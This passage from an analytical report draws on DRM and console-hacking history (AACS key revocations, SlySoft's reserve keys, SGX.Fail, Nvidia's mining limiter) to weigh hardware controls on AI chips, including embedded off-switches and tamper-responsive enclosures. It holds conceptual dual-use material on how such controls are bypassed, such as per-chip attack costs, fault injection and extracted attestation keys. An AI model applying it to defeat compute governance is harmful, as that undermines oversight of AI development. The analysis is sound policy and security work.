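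Attackers can also publish a processing key, an intermediate value that a player derives from its device keys. Many players derive the same one, so publishing it reveals little about which device the attackers cracked, as Hal Finney noted in a message quoted in *AACS and Processing Key* (Metzger, 2007). In the case Finney was discussing, AACS LA knew anyway because the attackers had made little attempt to hide which software they were using.

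Even when AACS LA knows the source, it may be better off doing nothing. Princeton CITP considers an attacker who secretly holds one player's device keys and releases title keys for a few films each week. If AACS LA revokes the device keys, the attacker has no further reason to keep them secret and can publish them, which would let anyone decrypt every disc sold so far. An attacker who understands this can release title keys just slowly enough to avoid provoking a revocation.

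### The first revocation

Attackers began decrypting individual HD DVD films in December 2006. They looked for keys in software players, which run on ordinary PCs where the owner can inspect memory. By January, websites listed title keys for about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon. Princeton CITP traced the keys to the software player WinDVD and possibly also to PowerDVD.

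On 24 January AACS LA confirmed the leak but said that it did "not represent an attack on the AACS system itself", according to TechNewsWorld's *HD DVD, Blu-ray Cracks Confirmed*. It blamed the makers of the players. AACS LA was right in that nobody had broken the encryption, but AACS gave every licensed player the means to open every disc, so the system was only as secure as the weakest player.

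The first device keys appeared online in late February. In April AACS LA announced that it was expiring the affected programs' keys and that users could get new ones through an online update. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007), new discs would carry instructions that stopped older versions of the software from playing them until the user installed the patch.

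The data needed to revoke the keys was a few kilobytes at most, but preparing for the revocation took months. AACS LA's licence gave player makers 90 days' notice so that they could update their products first. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) gives another reason for the delay. The makers had to reorganise their software as well as change the keys, or attackers could have repeated their earlier analysis and found the new keys at once. Studios reportedly postponed some films while they waited. The post's guess was that attackers would need about three weeks to extract the new keys.

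The first discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. Customers who got copies early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. Five days before the release, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its AnyDVD program to handle the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had taken a key from a different player some time before and kept it in reserve until AACS LA had revoked all the others.

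AACS LA could examine AnyDVD to work out which player SlySoft had used, but then the 90 days would start again. At that pace, four reserve keys would last attackers about a year. In April 2008, SlySoft again stayed ahead, supporting a new version of the media key block weeks before any disc used it, according to Engadget's *SlySoft stays one step ahead of AACS* (2008).

The software players could download new keys, but revoking a hardware player that its owner can't update would permanently stop it from playing new films. Unique device keys limit that damage to one unit, but an attacker can repeat the extraction on another unit of the same model, as with the Xbox 360's disc drives. AACS LA would then have to revoke units one by one or cut off every customer who owns that model.

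### 4K discs on PCs

For 4K Blu-ray, the industry tried to keep the secrets from PC owners. Licensed playback on a PC required Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's trusted execution environment, which runs part of a program in encrypted memory called an enclave. A remote server could use attestation to check that the enclave was running the genuine player before sending it any keys.

In the 2022 paper *SGX.Fail*, Stephan van Schaik and colleagues examined how well SGX protected disc keys in PowerDVD, the main licensed player. By then, researchers had published a series of attacks that extracted data from SGX enclaves. Intel had responded with updates, but these took a long time to reach PCs, and many owners had to install them by hand. PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, had to either turn away paying customers whose machines were out of date or accept machines with publicly known flaws. Van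 Schaik and colleagues found that CyberLink had compromised on security and that SGX did not protect the keys as intended.

Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th-generation Core line, but kept it in server chips. Licensed 4K playback still depended on SGX, so customers who bought a newer PC could not use the approved software to play discs they already owned.

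## How far the record carries over to AI chips

Rohlf (2024) calls controls on AI chips "conceptually very similar" to DRM but says they would face much more determined attackers. In CNAS's review of the track record of similar technology, the most encouraging example was the iPhone's Secure Enclave, the part of the phone's chip that protects sensitive data. Rohlf agrees that the Secure Enclave has largely withstood attacks in recent years, but he points out that nobody gains as much from jailbreaking an iPhone as from getting around export controls. Most iPhone owners also want the Secure Enclave to work, because it protects their own data from thieves.

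Rohlf believes a control would have to be "near perfect" to have long-term value. His more usable test is that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips the attacker bypasses. A control fails this test if attackers can break it through a memory bug shared by every chip, since the same code works on all of them. It does better if they have to extract a unique key from each chip with custom hardware.

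### When an attack pays

Suppose that an attacker spends F to find a method and then c to apply it to each chip, and that each unlocked chip is worth v more than a locked one. Bypassing N chips costs F + cN and yields vN, so the attack pays once

N > F/(v − c)

If c is at least as large as v, the attack never pays.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that F is $10 million, c is $5,000 and v is $25,000. The attacker gains $20,000 on each chip and recovers the initial cost after 500 chips. On a console, v is only the price of a few games. If v is $200 and c is $100, the attacker needs 100,000 consoles to recover the same $10 million. Console pirates rarely had to spend that much, though, because hobbyists often did the research for free and published it.

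Tavenner cites an estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips, which is 900 times the break-even number. The estimate is very uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. But even a tenth of the estimate would be 90 times the break-even number.

At this scale F hardly matters. An attacker unlocking 450,000 chips would profit unless F exceeded $9 billion. Raising c above $25,000 would make the same attack unprofitable however small F was. A chip that takes years to break, as the Xbox One did, therefore gives its maker time, but it deters large-scale smuggling only if each additional chip is also expensive to unlock.

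The value v depends on what else the attacker can get. Rohlf notes that the controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because buyers will otherwise choose chips without them. He also expected China to keep investing heavily in its own chip production. Good substitutes would make attacks less profitable, but they would also make the controls pointless.

### Earlier controls on Nvidia's chips

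Nvidia has already tried to stop owners from using its graphics chips to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's mining speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. The next month Nvidia accidentally released a developer version of its driver software that lifted the limit. Nvidia strengthened the limiter on later cards, but mining programs gradually recovered the lost speed, and one reached full speed by May 2022.

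The limiter had to recognise mining from the pattern of calculations, which gave miners something to disguise. An operating licence avoids this weakness because the chip only has to check whether it has permission to run, but rules that treat AI training differently from other work share it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. The accidental driver release is relevant to any control, because the maker can defeat its own protection by signing the wrong file.

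In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD processors. According to the researchers' statement in SecurityWeek, the attack also breaks Nvidia's attestation, which relies on those processors. Intel (2025) replied that its product is still not meant to prevent such physical attacks, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix.

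This position is reasonable for a product that protects cloud customers, whose data sits in guarded buildings, but it does not help when the attacker owns the chip. Ansari quotes a similar finding from researchers at RAND, a US think tank, that the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### Advantages for the attacker

Console makers faced hobbyists and small companies, while an AI chip's owner may have a government's help. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid rules to attack mainly firmware and software. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also use fault injection or measure a chip's power use to work out its secrets. States could edit or probe the circuits inside a chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips.

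In *Part II* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Petrie and Aarne (2025) are less confident. They imagine a state that openly breaks a treaty, assigns thousands of experts to the problem and sets up a systematic process for disabling the controls. Whether this works depends on the success rate, the equipment and the time each chip takes. The Xbox 360 partly supports their view, since repair shops could carry out attacks that only experts could have discovered. But a repair shop could not edit circuits a few nanometres wide, and nobody has published a cost per chip that would settle the disagreement.

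Ansari thinks a state is more likely to insert a backdoor while a chip is being designed, made or packaged, because that would compromise a whole production run. A treaty would make this harder to prevent, since the states it restrains might insist on helping to design the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* treats the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem for this use of trusted execution environments.

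Attackers who break AI chip security would also have more reason than console hackers to keep their methods secret. Console hackers gave talks and published code, so makers soon learned what to fix. A smuggler who can unlock chips would want the licence issuer to believe that the licences still work. The closest precedent is SlySoft, which kept a Blu-ray key in reserve, but it sold its software openly, so AACS LA could study it. Secrecy matters most in the covert setting, where the attacker fears being caught. Even an openly defiant state would probably hide its method, so that the maker could not fix the flaw in the next generation of chips.

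Legal and commercial pressure is also weaker for AI chips. Sony could deny online services to owners who refused its updates, but a company can train AI models without any service from the chip's maker. Such pressure can still work on a cloud company in a friendly country, because the company has assets to lose and wants to buy more chips. The law has little force in the open setting, where the owner's government may be paying for the attack.

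### Advantages for the defender

Inspectors can visit the data centres that hold large numbers of AI chips, whereas consoles are spread across millions of homes. In the covert setting, an owner would have to tamper with many chips without leaving marks or any employee revealing it. Petrie and Aarne compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in the deception. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Volkswagen sold many cars before it was caught. Inspections don't help in the open setting, or with smuggled chips in a building that inspectors don't know about.

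A single hacked console is useful to its owner, but training a leading AI model takes at least thousands of chips, so any cost per chip adds up in both settings. Defenders lose this advantage when the target is a secret. One compromised chip may be enough to steal a valuable AI model, and one extracted device key is enough to forge that chip's attestations, although a verifier should become suspicious if attestations for thousands of chips use the same key.

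AI chips also become outdated sooner than consoles. Petrie and Aarne, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A defence as durable as the Xbox One's would easily outlast that period. But four of the five consoles in Steil's table were hacked within a year, and a control that failed as quickly would leave a chip unprotected for most of its useful life.

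The same turnover delays the controls. Petrie and Aarne add one to four years to redesign all the leading chips, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work until protected chips displace unprotected ones at the frontier. Until then, Rohlf's objection about buyers choosing other chips applies.

AI chips are expensive enough that their price can cover added protection. Microsoft didn't have that room with the first Xbox, which it sold below cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that added costs would become a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, at 5% if regulations required the protection, and at 20% if it had high-level support. On $25,000 of equipment, 5% is $1,250, which is more than the price of a console. This money could pay for stronger protection in either setting, but it can't shorten the years of design and testing.

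### Thousands of off-switches

If one check at start-up is too easy to bypass, a maker could add many more. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and blocks it unless the chip has permission to run:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner.
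2. The licence issuer signs a licence for that number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops its part of the chip.

A smuggled chip stops working by itself when the licences stop, even if the issuer can't reach it. The blocks in the main design also store no secrets for an attacker to extract, which avoids the weakness that exposed Blu-ray players and Nvidia's attestation.

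Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add detectors for fault injection and defences against attackers who measure power use. The concern about power measurement applies less to the main design, which holds no secret that such measurements could reveal. Even if each block needed three times as many transistors, all 10,000 would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

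The blocks add far more to an attacker's work if the attacker must defeat them all at once. Suppose a fault defeats a given block 1% of the time, the rate for each of the two faults in the Xbox One attack. Defeating ten blocks at the same moment would take 10^20 attempts on average if they failed independently. But each block keeps its own allowance, so an attacker might be able to defeat them one at a time. That would take about 100 attempts per block, or a million for a chip with 10,000 blocks, which a machine could make. The attacker would have to start again whenever the chip lost power. Petrie suggests detectors that reset a block's allowance on sensing a fault. These may matter more than the number of blocks, because a disturbance meant for one block could then undo progress on its neighbours.

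Extra blocks provide little protection against a weakness they all share. If every block has the same design flaw, one discovery could defeat all of them. If someone steals the issuer's signing key, they can forge licences that every block will accept. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, the signature scheme that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3.

Petrie recognises these risks and proposes combining several independently designed types of block, with mathematical proofs that the circuits behave as intended. Several parties would have to cooperate to sign a licence, and different batches of chips would accept different keys, so one stolen key would not unlock every chip. These measures address the failures that did the most damage to consoles, but they also make the system harder to run, and a fault in the blocks could stop an honest owner's chip from working.

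### Enclosures that disable the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEGs, devices that seal an AI chip and a second processor in one enclosure. The second processor would check everything that goes in or out. Sensors would detect an attempt to open the enclosure, for example by measuring a fine conductive mesh in its walls. The device would then erase its keys and, if its makers had chosen this option, permanently disable the AI chip. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off.

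Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for verification, but the open setting requires enclosures that respond to tampering immediately, because an owner who has stopped cooperating won't let inspectors in to check for it.

A destructive response raises the attacker's cost per chip. In the illustrative example, if each attempt costs $5,000, a replacement chip costs $25,000, and half of all attempts destroy the chip, then each success takes two attempts and one ruined chip. That comes to $35,000, and the attack never breaks even. But attackers improve with practice. If only one attempt in ten destroyed the chip, each success would cost about $8,300, and the attack would break even after 600 chips. At a failure rate of 40%, each success costs $25,000, the same as a replacement chip.

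The record of existing enclosures is encouraging but thin. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices that hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of any of them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. The Xbox One also had no known public break until 2026. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate what this would cost per device, and the economic case for enclosures depends on that cost.

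AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security devices that hold these ratings. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to carry it out without leaving a way in for tools. Repairs are another problem, because a technician can't open a sealed enclosure to replace a part. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A false alarm could also destroy a working chip. Ansari adds that a single processor in a single enclosure is a single point of failure, although it also lets designers concentrate their defences. Putting Petrie's off-switches inside an enclosure would reduce that risk, but designers would have to solve both sets of engineering problems.

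Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Funding has been modest. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about $4 million in grants and an early prototype in November 2024, but says that flexHEGs were not ready for deployment and that no project was active when the post was published.

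### What AI changes

AI tools make it cheaper to search for flaws, as the reported use of Codex on the Switch 2 suggests. In the cost model, this mainly reduces F. If F fell from $10 million to $100,000, the illustrative attack would break even after five chips instead of 500. The saving would matter little to large smugglers, but smaller groups could afford to try, and the first break would probably come sooner. The greater danger is that a cheaper search leads to a software flaw that makes the physical work on each chip unnecessary, which would also bring c close to zero.

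Chip makers can use the same tools, with the advantage that they have the full design and can correct it. They can fix flaws in the boot ROM only until the chip goes into production, while attackers can keep searching for them with every new AI model. This is a reason to put as little code as possible in the ROM and to prove it correct before manufacture.

AI could also weaken the cryptography. If it helped attackers forge the type of signature that a boot ROM checks, they could make the chip accept altered firmware without stealing a key or touching the hardware. The result would resemble Sony's loss of its keys, but without any mistake by the maker. Websites can switch to a new algorithm with an update, but Ansari notes that cryptography built into hardware can require new hardware once it becomes obsolete. Petrie therefore wants each chip to carry blocks that work in different ways. Some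 would use algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and others would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits shared with the licence issuer.
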